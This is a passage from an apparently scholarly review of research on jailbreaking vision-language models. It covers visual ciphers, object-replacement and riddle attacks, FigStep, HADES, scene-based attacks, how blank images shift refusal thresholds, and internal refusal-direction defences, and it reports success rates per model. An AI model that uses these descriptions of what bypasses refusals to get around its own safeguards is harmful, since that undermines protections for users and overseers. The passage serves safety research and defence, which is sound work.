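The noise result shows that extra panels have little effect unless they depict something. Distraction could explain the other results, but the photographs may also have made the task look more ordinary, because the typed message described the pictures as potentially useful, which is more believable of photographs than of noise. Simplifying the typed message also lowered the rate from 44 to 32 per cent.

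It is also unclear whether this attack needs an image. Splitting a request changes its wording, and each part may seem less harmful than the whole. Yang and colleagues did not report the success rate for the same parts typed as text, so their experiment can't separate the effect of splitting the request from the effect of drawing its parts.

### Four ways to imply a request

Azulay and colleagues (ICML 2026) made this comparison for attacks in which the model has to infer the harmful meaning. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and developed four attacks.

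The *visual cipher* writes the request in invented symbols and provides a key. *Object replacement* swaps a harmful object in a scene for a harmless one, such as a banana, but keeps the surroundings that reveal what belongs there. *Text replacement* does the same with a word on a book cover, poster or sign. The *riddles* are picture analogies whose missing answer is a term from the request. In the last three attacks, the typed message has placeholders in place of the harmful terms.

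Each attack has a text-only version. The textual cipher uses invented words, and the textual riddles describe the analogies in sentences. The two replacement attacks share one textual version, which gives the model sentences in which a harmless word replaces a harmful one.

Three language models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each response as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. Each response received the majority rating, or the lowest rating if there was no majority. All three judges agreed on 84 per cent of responses. Of their disagreements, only 4 per cent were between refusal and compliance, while 35 per cent were between misunderstanding and compliance. Two of the judges were also among the six models attacked.

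These are the percentages of requests for which at least one of five attempts produced full compliance. For the riddles, any successful combination counted.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, text | 10.7 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| Cipher, pictures | 40.9 | 97.5 | 14.5 | 8.2 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
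| Replacement, text | 8.1 | 58.8 | 19.0 | 16.9 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| Object replacement | 4.1 | 52.0 | 45.6 | 11.5 | 35.6 | 41.1 |
| Text replacement | 12.9 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 14.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Riddles, text | 39.6 | 67.9 | – | 24.5 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| Riddles, pictures | 13.8 | 52.2 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 29.6 | 38.4 |

The text replacement figures are a little uncertain, because an appendix on that attack counts partial compliance as success and the main text doesn't.

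### Is there a gap between text and pictures?

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harmful meaning in pictures, a problem they call the "cross-modality alignment gap". Their best example is the visual cipher, which succeeded on 65 of the 159 requests against Claude Haiku 4.5, while the textual cipher succeeded on 17. For cybercrime requests, the success rate rose from 6 per cent with the textual cipher to 73 per cent with the visual one.

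The other results don't show a consistent advantage for pictures. Of the 23 comparisons in the table, the visual version did better in 11 and the textual version in 12. On average, the visual version did better by only 0.4 percentage points. On GPT-5.2, the visual cipher led by 13 requests to 9, which could easily be chance, and 11 of the 13 were requests for misinformation. Riddles worked better as text, by 11 to 26 points, on all five models that have results for both versions.

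But the success rate is a poor test of the claim, because it mixes a model's willingness to help with its ability to understand the picture. Safety training might carry over badly to pictures while the attacks still fail because the model can't solve them. Azulay and colleagues' ratings of individual responses make it possible to separate the two. The last column here is calculated from those ratings and leaves out the misunderstandings:

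| Attack and model | Refused | Misunderstood | Complied, at least in part | Refused, if not misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5, text | 95% | 1% | 4% | 96% |
| Cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5, pictures | 46% | 37% | 17% | 73% |
| Cipher, Qwen3-VL-32B, text | 33% | 2% | 65% | 34% |
| Cipher, Qwen3-VL-32B, pictures | 20% | 13% | 67% | 23% |
| Riddles, Claude Haiku 4.5, text | 38% | 37% | 25% | 60% |
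| Riddles, Claude Haiku 4.5, pictures | 26% | 68% | 6% | 80% |
| Riddles, Qwen3-VL-235B, text | 27% | 38% | 35% | 44% |
| Riddles, Qwen3-VL-235B, pictures | 12% | 70% | 17% | 42% |

With the cipher, both models refused less often when the request came in pictures, even when misunderstandings are excluded. This supports the claim, although the overall success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B barely show the difference. With the riddles, again excluding misunderstandings, Claude refused picture versions more often than written ones, and Qwen3-VL-235B refused both about equally often.

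The calculation is rough because a model can refuse a suspicious puzzle without solving it, but it still suggests that the gap depends on the attack and the model. Mismatched generalisation could explain this if Claude Haiku 4.5's training covered ciphers in text but not in symbols. If training had covered neither form of the riddle, the picture version would have no advantage over the text version.

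### When failure is not safety

The misunderstandings also make these numbers a less reliable guide to later models. Claude misunderstood 37 per cent of the visual ciphers. If it had understood them all and refused at the same rate, it would have complied with 27 per cent instead of 17. On the two Qwen models, misunderstandings made up 45 to 64 per cent of the responses to the visual replacement attacks, while refusals never exceeded about 16 per cent. Most of these failures are weak evidence of whether the models would have helped had they understood. Azulay and colleagues therefore warn that such attacks may become stronger as models get better at visual reasoning.

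Better understanding might instead help a model recognise that a request is harmful. The visual cipher succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Flash but only 14.5 per cent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to be that much worse at matching symbols to words, so a difference in safety training is the more likely cause.

### The older attacks on newer models

Azulay and colleagues also ran the attacks of 2023 and 2024 on their six models, with the same judges and up to five attempts:

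| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 45.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 49.1 | 11.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, drawn phrase | 5.0 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 6.3 | 22.2 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 48.7 | 56.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 11.5 | 20.3 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 44.6 | 60.8 |
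| HADES | 9.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 32.0 |

Contrary to Li and colleagues' prediction, HADES did not become more effective as models got better at reading text in images. Its success rates on newer models are far below the 72 per cent it reached on Gemini Pro Vision in 2024, although the 2024 test used different requests and judges. Developers have probably trained newer models both to read text in images and to refuse it when it is harmful.

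The generated picture now works better than the drawn phrase on all six models, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' result on LLaVA-1.5. This would make sense if safety training became effective against drawn text sooner than against pictures of objects, and newer models recognise those objects better.

FigStep, the simplest of these attacks, still worked on 46 per cent of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5, a higher rate than any of Azulay and colleagues' own visual attacks achieved on that model. In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used different requests and a different judge. FigStep's success rate in their tests was 33 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5, the same as for a single attempt in Azulay and colleagues' study, and averaged 40 per cent over eight models. The related-picture attack from MM-SafetyBench averaged 19 per cent.

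An attack's success on one model does not reliably predict its success on another. In Azulay and colleagues' tests, FigStep succeeded more than four times as often on Qwen3-VL-235B as on the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B. Wu and colleagues tested MML, which disguises words in a picture and has the model recover them. It succeeded 95 per cent of the time on Gemini 3.5 Flash and never on Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Harm that depends on the scene

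In all the attacks so far, the attacker removes words from a harmful request and uses a picture to supply them. Wu and colleagues studied complete questions about an activity shown in a picture. Suppose the picture shows a half-copied parking permit on a desk, and the user asks what still needs doing. The question would be harmless with most pictures, and a helpful answer is harmful only because of what this one shows.

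To measure how often models give such answers, they paired 75 images from the web with questions. The images are split equally between activities that have not yet begun, are under way, and are over. Each image appears in its original form and in four artistic styles, which makes 375 cases. Across five open and three commercial models, the attack success rate averaged 59 per cent, ranging from 46 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B to 72 per cent on GLM-4.1V-9B. The average varied little by style, from 57 to 62 per cent.

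The criterion for success was fairly lenient. GPT-4o mini rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and its detail and its fit with the intended harmful aim each from 1 to 5. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 3 on every scale. The average harmfulness was about 5. In a check on 50 responses from one model, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of three people 92 per cent of the time and counted slightly fewer successes than they did. This supports its ratings, but doesn't test whether the threshold was too low, because the people applied the same one.

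Some of these failures are also harder to define than failures on explicit requests. A person who asks about a suspicious scene may want to stop what is happening or report it. A model that refused every such question would deny help to honest users, and the benchmark has no matching set of harmless scenes to measure this over-refusal.

Wu and colleagues also built an automated attack, S3TA, that turns an existing harmful request into one or more scenes and combines the model's answers to questions about them. On seven categories of MM-SafetyBench requests, its success rate averaged 71 per cent across the eight models. The rates on the commercial models were 71 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, 55 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

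The researchers removed parts of S3TA to measure how much the pictures contributed to its success against Qwen3-VL-8B. The original requests succeeded 7 per cent of the time, and so did S3TA's questions without their pictures. With the pictures, the rate rose to 88 per cent. It reached 95 per cent when Qwen3-VL-8B also checked whether each scene was recognisable and the program had unclear ones redrawn. This is the most direct evidence that an attack can succeed more often when the model perceives the pictures more clearly, at least if the model rarely recognises the harm.

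The comparison doesn't show that the model is less safe with pictures than with text, because without its picture the question lacks the information the model needs to give a harmful answer. A fair comparison would describe the scene in words, as Azulay and colleagues did with their riddles. Oddly, the original requests and the questions without pictures succeeded on exactly the same 29 of 424 cases, although the two inputs are very different. An evaluation error could explain this, but it probably wouldn't account for a difference of 81 points.

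### Signs inside the model

Both groups looked for internal signs that these attacks weaken refusal. Azulay and colleagues measured a *refusal direction* in Qwen3-VL-32B, computed from the average difference between the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. In the later layers, the vectors pointed most strongly in this direction for harmful text and less strongly for harmful images. The alignment was much weaker for requests disguised by object replacement, but it was also weak for the text version, so disguise seems to matter at least as much as the use of an image.

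They also examined which words the layers of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, favoured when it described 20 pictures in which a harmless object had replaced a dangerous one. Words for the dangerous object stayed prominent in the later layers, and words for the harmless object recovered only at the end. The researchers suggest that the model may infer the harmful meaning too late to trigger its refusal mechanism.

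This explanation is still tentative because the two measurements come from different models, and the second used a prompt that asked for a one-word description, not for help with anything harmful. Azulay and colleagues also did not test whether changing the refusal signal would change the answers.

Wu and colleagues instead measured the similarity between a model's internal state and a list of words about refusal and risk. They compared several attacks on 75 tasks in three models. Scene questions produced a pattern close to that of MM-SafetyBench's related pictures, but the signal was weaker in the later layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The difference was not statistically reliable in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

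The signal also depended on how the model's answer began. Scene questions produced a weaker signal than gradient-optimised images when Qwen3-VL-8B answered freely, but a slightly stronger one when the researchers made every answer start with the same words.

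## What an image changes in the decision to refuse

An image can carry the harmful part of a request, but it can also change how a model responds to a request that the user has typed out in full. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the second effect. The content of the image may matter, for instance when it shows what the request is about. Any image may have an effect just by being in the input. An image may shift the backbone's internal vectors from a region where the model refuses to one where it answers. Developers may also have weakened the backbone's refusals earlier, when they retrained it to read images.

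These explanations are compatible. A shift in the internal vectors could be how any picture takes effect, and training could determine which way the shift goes. Much of the evidence shows only that some internal signal differs when the model refuses, not that the signal causes the refusal. Experiments are more informative when they change one thing, such as the picture, the training or an internal vector, and check whether the model still refuses.

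### Measuring the refusal threshold

If a model starts refusing fewer harmful requests, it may have become worse at distinguishing them from harmless ones, or less likely to refuse requests of any kind. A test that contains only harmful requests can't show which of these happened.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, therefore used both kinds of request. They borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, a standard way to separate how well someone distinguishes two things from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

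d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The formulas treat the model as if it scored every request by how objectionable it seems and refused those above a cut-off. The scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres is d′, and c is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between them. When c rises, the model refuses fewer requests of both kinds.

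One of the models was a version of LLaVA-1.5 called Clean. Adding a blank image changed its refusals like this:

| Input | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 61.8% | 20.9% | 0.30 | −0.81 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Request with a blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | −0.54 | −1.66 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The model refused less than half as many harmful requests as before, but it separated harmful from harmless requests equally well. Its threshold for refusing had risen by 0.85 on the scale of c. If H had fallen this far while F stayed at 20.9 per cent, d′ would have dropped to about 0.27.

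The measures also work for text models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies them to the effect of a developer's standing instructions, and its title is its main result.

### What a blank image does

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 open VLMs. Five have an optional reasoning mode and were tested with it on and off, making 22 settings in total. The requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal; 1,319 were harmless but sounded risky, and 655 were harmful. None mentions an image. The researchers sent each request alone and with a plain white image, and another open model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

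The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, which means that the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. Ten settings became stricter and seven became looser. In this selection, a positive shift means that the model refused more:

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Threshold shift | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% | +0.76 | −0.14 |
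| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | +0.73 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | +0.52 | −0.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% | +0.48 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 92.7% → 91.6% | 40.9% → 45.3% | +0.03 (unclear) | −0.19 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.29 | −0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% | −0.54 | +0.11 |
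| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | −0.85 | +0.01 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% | −0.95 | +0.36 |

In 14 settings the refusal rate changed clearly for both kinds of request, and in each of them both rates moved in the same direction. The result doesn't depend much on the judge, since a second judge agreed with the first on 95 per cent of the answers and found a clear shift in 18 settings.

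A shift in the refusal threshold describes some models better than others. Pixtral-12B is classed as having a looser threshold, but it refused about as many harmless requests as before and only half as many harmful ones, so it mainly got worse at telling the two apart. Across the 22 settings, d′, which measures this ability, clearly fell in eight, clearly rose in three and did not clearly change in eleven.

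The drop in refusals is also an upper limit on what an attacker gains, because Zhang and colleagues didn't grade the answers, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless. But their results provide a baseline for judging other attacks. If an attack adds a picture to a request, some of its success may come from adding any picture at all, as the HADES results on LLaVA-1.5 had already suggested.

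### Photographs and filler text

To find out whether it mattered that the image was white, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with an ordinary photograph, the same one for every request. Across the 22 settings, the shifts it caused correlated at 0.97 with those caused by the blank image. With 20 different photographs in rotation, the correlation was 0.93. There were some exceptions. On Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, for example, the blank image caused a shift of +0.64 and the 20 photographs only +0.12.

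The size and number of images made little difference. The researchers also tried smaller and larger blank images and sets of four small ones in most of the settings. Where the original blank image had clearly shifted the threshold, these all shifted it in the same direction, and the smallest image usually had at least three-quarters of the original's effect.

An image also makes the input longer, by 194 to 4,160 tokens in these tests, and length alone might affect refusal. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same token length. The blank image had clearly shifted the threshold in 15 of the settings they tested this way. The filler moved the threshold far less than the image did in nine of these, and in the opposite direction in two. In the other four, including Gemma-3-12B, the filler moved it about as far as the image or further, so length may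 be the cause there.

The presence of an image therefore changes refusal in most of these models, whatever the image shows. But all the photographs were harmless and unrelated to the request, so these tests don't rule out that content also has an effect.

### Blocking attention to the image

A backbone of this kind computes the vectors for each token only from that token and the ones before it. In 19 of the settings the image came after the request, so the request's vectors were identical with and without the image. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of these 19. The image must therefore act after the request, at the visual tokens, at the few tokens that end the user's turn and open the model's, or during the answer.

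Zhang and colleagues then intervened on this route in five models. They left the visual tokens in the input but blocked all later positions from attending to them, so that the backbone could not draw on the image as it prepared and wrote the answer. These are the percentages of requests refused:

| Model and requests | No image | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
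| MiMo-VL-7B, harmless | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, harmless | 20.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, harmless | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

Blocking attention moved refusal back towards its level without an image, whether the image had made the model refuse more or less often. The result for Kimi-VL is uncertain because it comes from only 100 requests.

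With the block in place, MiMo-VL refused more harmless requests than it did with no image. This could be a side effect of the block, or it could be caused by the visual tokens, which still take up places in the sequence and push later tokens further along. In the two LLaVA versions, the image comes before the request, so the block also changes how the backbone reads the request. The test can't show which of these changes restored the refusals.

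### Does refusal depend mainly on the text?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had already reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". They tested ten open VLMs on 472 harmful requests, each on its own and with seven kinds of image, including a blank one, a harmless photograph and a harmful picture. Half of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests in all eight conditions. Zhang and colleagues call Li and colleagues' conclusion incorrect.

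The measurements themselves hardly conflict. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found that adding a blank image raised refusal of harmful requests from 97.0 to 98.5 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues found a rise from 96.9 to 98.5. Only Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless requests that sound risky, and the blank image raised refusal of those from 50 to 78 per cent. Both studies found that Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter with an image.

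The choice of requests explains most of the difference. Li and colleagues chose requests that models consistently refuse without an image, and they limit their conclusion to such requests. Their harmless requests were ordinary instructions, which the models refused 1 to 6 per cent of the time. Few requests in either group were near the cut-off, where a shift has the most effect. If an image lowers c by 0.5 and leaves d′ unchanged, a refusal rate of 97 per cent rises by about two percentage points, while a rate of 50 per cent rises by 19.

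The choice of models matters too. Li and colleagues' ten models did not include MiMo-VL or LLaVA-1.5 Clean, which both became much looser in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Some of Li and colleagues' own results show that pictures can strongly affect whether a model refuses. They used the same neutral wording each time to ask models to list the steps of the activity in a picture. When the picture was harmful, refusal rates ranged from 10 to 93 per cent across models. The wording can't explain these refusals unless the models also refuse the same question about harmless pictures. Refusal rates were higher for pictures of harmful text, from 62 to 100 per cent, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models treating the words like typed text. Harmful pictures also led Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse 25 per cent of unrelated harmless requests, up from 2 per cent without a picture.

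The text therefore determines whether the model refuses when a request is blatantly harmful and the model is well trained to refuse it. An image can change the outcome if the request is near the cut-off for refusal or the model has weaker safety training.

### Testing properties of the picture

An attack image weakens refusal more than a blank one does. To find out why, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tested five models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. They varied the image but kept the wording of each request the same.

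GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1.3 per cent of the requests sent alone and to none sent with a harmless, unrelated picture. With a picture from CS-DJ, the attack that spreads a request over a collage, the attack success rate was 28.4 per cent. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern. These results don't contradict the blank-image results, because GPT-4o rarely complied with these requests even when they were sent alone, and Chen and colleagues counted only answers specific and convincing enough to be useful.

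Attack pictures differ from harmless ones in many ways at once. Chen and colleagues measured the pictures' pixel variety, compressed file size, source, number of tiles and similarity to the request. They attributed a difference in attack success to one of these properties only if none of the others had changed.

By this rule, one of their own earlier experiments was not good evidence that complicated pictures distract a model from noticing harm. Success on Gemma-3-4B rose by 46 percentage points as the number of tiles in a collage grew from one to twelve. But the words of the request were not visible in the smaller collages, so the experiment may only have measured whether the model could read them.

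In a corrected test, the researchers varied the number of distinct background pictures and kept the grid and the visible words fixed. With one, three and nine pictures, the success rate was 46.0, 46.0 and 45.4 per cent on Gemma-3-4B, and 18.5, 20.8 and 22.0 per cent on Qwen3-VL-8B. The rise on Qwen3-VL-8B was small enough to be due to chance, so varying the background pictures had no detectable effect. The researchers haven't yet run a corrected test of the number of tiles.

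Incidental details also had large effects. Two versions of a CS-DJ collage that differed in padding and borders succeeded 60 and 41 per cent of the time on Gemma-3-4B. Chen and colleagues ran each request only once for this comparison, but the 19-point gap is larger than many of the effects researchers have attributed to a picture's meaning.

Only one property passed the test, the picture's relevance to the request. Chen and colleagues made collages of generated scenes that matched each request, then shuffled the scenes so that each request came with scenes made for another. The source, number of tiles, pixel variety and file size stayed the same. On Qwen3-VL-8B, shuffling lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points, from about 30 per cent. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 1 in 10,000, the smallest value the statistical test could give.

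This test changes the picture itself, so it is better evidence than a comparison of different attacks. But it is one result on one model, and the other four models showed no statistically significant effect. The shuffled scenes were also made for harmful requests, so a scene of some other crime may have made the model more likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues have not yet tried harmless generated scenes. Success rates varied by up to 18 points depending on the judge, although the same judge scored both versions here.

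### Refusal directions

The experiments so far changed what the model received. Other researchers look for the effect of an image in the backbone's internal vectors. They often use a refusal direction. Azulay and colleagues computed theirs from harmful and harmless prompts, while another version compares requests the model refuses with requests it answers:

r = mean(h, refused) − mean(h, answered)

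Here h is the vector at the last token before the answer, at some chosen layer. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, then h · r̂ measures how far a vector points towards refusal. Removing the direction means replacing h with

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

For example, if h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), the model continues with (0, 4).

Measuring h · r̂ shows only a correlation, and such a signal does not reliably predict what an image does. Zhang and colleagues checked how much of the blank image's effect on harmless requests it could predict. It predicted 81 per cent of the change on LLaVA-1.5 Clean and 56 per cent on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, but about twice the actual drop on MiMo-VL. It predicted almost no change on Kimi-VL and LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, although their refusals did change.

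In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, they also calculated the average change that the blank image made to the vector at the last input token, at one middle layer. When they added this change to the vector for requests without an image, refusals of 100 harmless requests rose from 44 to 65. When they subtracted it for requests with an image, refusals fell from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. Changing this one vector thus reproduced about half of the image's effect on refusals, at least in this model.

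### The representation-shift account

The image pushed Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct towards refusing. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where an image instead pushes a model towards answering harmful requests.

Earlier researchers had suggested that an image makes the model less able to recognise harm. Wei and colleagues object that much of the evidence came from requests in which a picture replaced the harmful words, so those tests changed the wording as well as adding an image. They kept the typed requests openly harmful and added pictures to them. They propose that the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

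They offer two kinds of evidence for this. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other models, the vectors for harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests formed three distinct groups. Many harmful answers also contained warnings, for example that something was illegal.

Both observations are correlations with other possible explanations. The harmless requests came from LLaVA's training data and the harmful ones from attack benchmarks, so the vectors might differ because of the topic or the type of picture. The vectors for refused and answered requests would differ in any case, because the model is about to write different words. The list of phrases that counted as warnings includes "please note that", which can appear in any answer.

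The next step in the account is easier to test. Let Δh be the change that the picture makes to the vector at the last token, and let d be a direction of length 1 that points from the average refused harmful request to the average answered one. The part of the change that pushes the model towards answering is

s = Δh · d

Wei and colleagues found that s was larger when the model answered a harmful request than when it refused, and near zero for harmless requests. It was also larger for pictures that were clearer or more closely related to the request, and these pictures were more successful as attacks. This fits Chen and colleagues' results with shuffled scenes, although the two studies used different models.

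Their proposed correction, JRS-Rem, subtracts this part of the change before the model begins its answer:

h′ = h − s · d, if s / ‖Δh‖ > 0.2

Suppose a picture changes the vector by Δh = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0). Then s = 3, the length of Δh is 5 and the ratio is 0.6, so the program subtracts (3, 0). The remaining change, (0, 4), can still give the model information about what the picture shows.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correction reduced the attack success rate from 85 to 12 per cent on HADES requests and from 81 to 12 per cent on MM-SafetyBench requests. Subtracting half of s reduced the HADES rate to only 46 per cent, and subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 84. Conversely, adding a push along d to harmful requests that the model had refused made it answer between 68 and 80 per cent of them, depending on the strength of the push. With a random direction, it answered less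 than 2 per cent.

These interventions show that the direction d affects whether LLaVA-1.5 refuses, but not that the model detects the harm in the requests it answers. The same interventions might have the same effect on a model that had not detected the harm.

The correction may also work by making the model refuse more readily in general. Wei and colleagues found that it barely lowered scores on three tests of ordinary abilities, such as school science questions. But they report no results on harmless requests that sound risky, which would reveal a change in the threshold and are needed to calculate d′ before and after the correction. The benefit is also smaller on newer models, which had less to correct. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the success rate on HADES requests fell from 2.4 to 0.9 per cent.

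### Harmless and harmful pictures shift the vectors alike

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared several corrections of this type on five open VLMs, at three layers in each. It also measured how harmless pictures and attack pictures changed the vectors for the same harmful requests. The two average changes pointed in similar directions at every layer tested, with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.99. In the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack pictures pushed the vectors further along the shared direction than harmless ones did. This supports the idea that much of the shift comes from the presence of a picture, and that its content determines how far the shift goes.

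Yin and colleagues then removed the average effect of a harmless picture. This raised the share of attack requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused from 16 to 62 per cent, while removing a random direction left it at 16 per cent. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer, this removal had a clearly larger effect than removing a random direction.

The size of the benefit depends on how refusals are counted. These figures come from searching the very start of each answer for typical refusal words, and by that measure removing the direction raised refusals by 41 percentage points on average. When a language model judged the answers instead, the models were already refusing 81 to 95 per cent of the attack requests before the direction was removed, and the average gain was only 8 points. The random direction still had no effect, so the intervention works, but the problem it solves may be much smaller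 than the word search suggests.

Yin and colleagues tested only requests that each model refused without a picture, so adding a picture could lower the refusal rate but not raise it. Their results are therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that many models become stricter with a picture.

The image direction only partly overlapped with a refusal direction computed from text alone, with an average cosine of 0.35. The image directions for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were almost at right angles, and neither restored refusals on the other model. This would be expected if, as Gupta and colleagues argue, each model has its own private internal vectors.

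### Safety neurons

Li and colleagues looked for smaller components. They define a neuron as a single number that a layer computes, and a *safety neuron* as one that helps cause refusal. They first selected neurons whose values differed between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then replaced each neuron's value with its average for harmless requests and measured whether the model became less likely to begin a refusal. After silencing the neurons they had found, they searched again for others that might cause refusal in their place.

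Using typed requests, they found between 48 and 130 safety neurons in each model, less than 0.01 per cent of the total. Silencing these neurons lowered refusal of openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, but the effect ranged from 8 points on Qwen3.5-9B to 87 on Qwen3-VL-2B. In some models, silencing them mostly removed stock refusal phrases, and the models still declined using different wording.

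The same search with harmful pictures and a neutral question found at most nine neurons in any model, and silencing them had no consistent effect on new pictures. But silencing the neurons found with text lowered refusal of harmful pictures by 20 points on average. A model therefore seems to refuse harmful pictures partly through the same mechanism that makes it refuse harmful text.

Li and colleagues infer that refusal of pictures also relies on signals spread across many neurons, which a search for individual neurons would miss. They tested this by removing directions from the vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For pictures, removing five directions lowered refusals by 33 points and removing 50 lowered them by 53, but removing the same numbers of random directions also lowered them by 11 and 25 points. For text, removing five directions lowered refusals by only 5 points and removing 100 by 7. Li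 and colleagues take this to mean that text safety is concentrated in a few directions, but such a small effect could also mean that the method missed most of the signals behind text refusals.

The neuron study is compatible with the blank-image study. An image could change whether the model refuses by altering the signals that reach the neurons identified using text, and those neurons could still produce the refusal. Neither group tested this directly.

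### Safety lost in visual training

A retrained backbone may refuse less even when the user sends no image. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-Chat-7B on the LLaVA data after using classifiers to filter out unsafe text and images. The attack success rate on text-only tests rose from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent. The training must have caused the increase, since the tests contained no images, and the filtering makes unsafe examples an unlikely reason.

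Refusals of harmless requests that sound risky also fell, from 68 to 19.6 per cent. If we count every harmful request that didn't get a harmful answer as refused, d′ hardly changed, from 0.79 to 0.75, while c rose by about 1.35, more than any shift Zhang and colleagues measured from a blank image. The calculation is rough because the two rates come from different benchmarks and judges, but it suggests that the model became much less likely to refuse requests in general, while its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones declined only a little.

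This training changed some layers that earlier research had linked to safety, but this is only a correlation. Ye and colleagues also point out that developers often keep the vision encoder frozen and give it no safety training of its own, but this can't explain a loss of safety on requests without images. The loss may not be specific to vision either, since Lee and colleagues note that fine-tuning often weakens a language model's refusals anyway.

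Training can also make a model refuse more readily. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on VLGuard, a set of safety examples for VLMs, raised the share of harmless requests that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused from 21 to 95 per cent.

Training may determine whether a blank image makes a model stricter or looser. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5 that have the same architecture, but only the Mixed version was trained on VLGuard examples. The blank image made that version stricter and the Clean version looser. It also made Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct stricter and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking looser, and these two models differ mainly in their later training. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open, but training can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL3.5-8B became looser with its reasoning mode off and slightly stricter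 with it on, using the same weights. Filler text of the same length as the image affected that model in much the same way, so the longer input may be the cause there.

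## Images planted by a third party

In the attacks described so far, the person who supplied the image usually also wanted the harmful answer. In a prompt injection, an honest user shows the model a scanned invoice, a screenshot of a web page, or some other picture in which a stranger has planted instructions.

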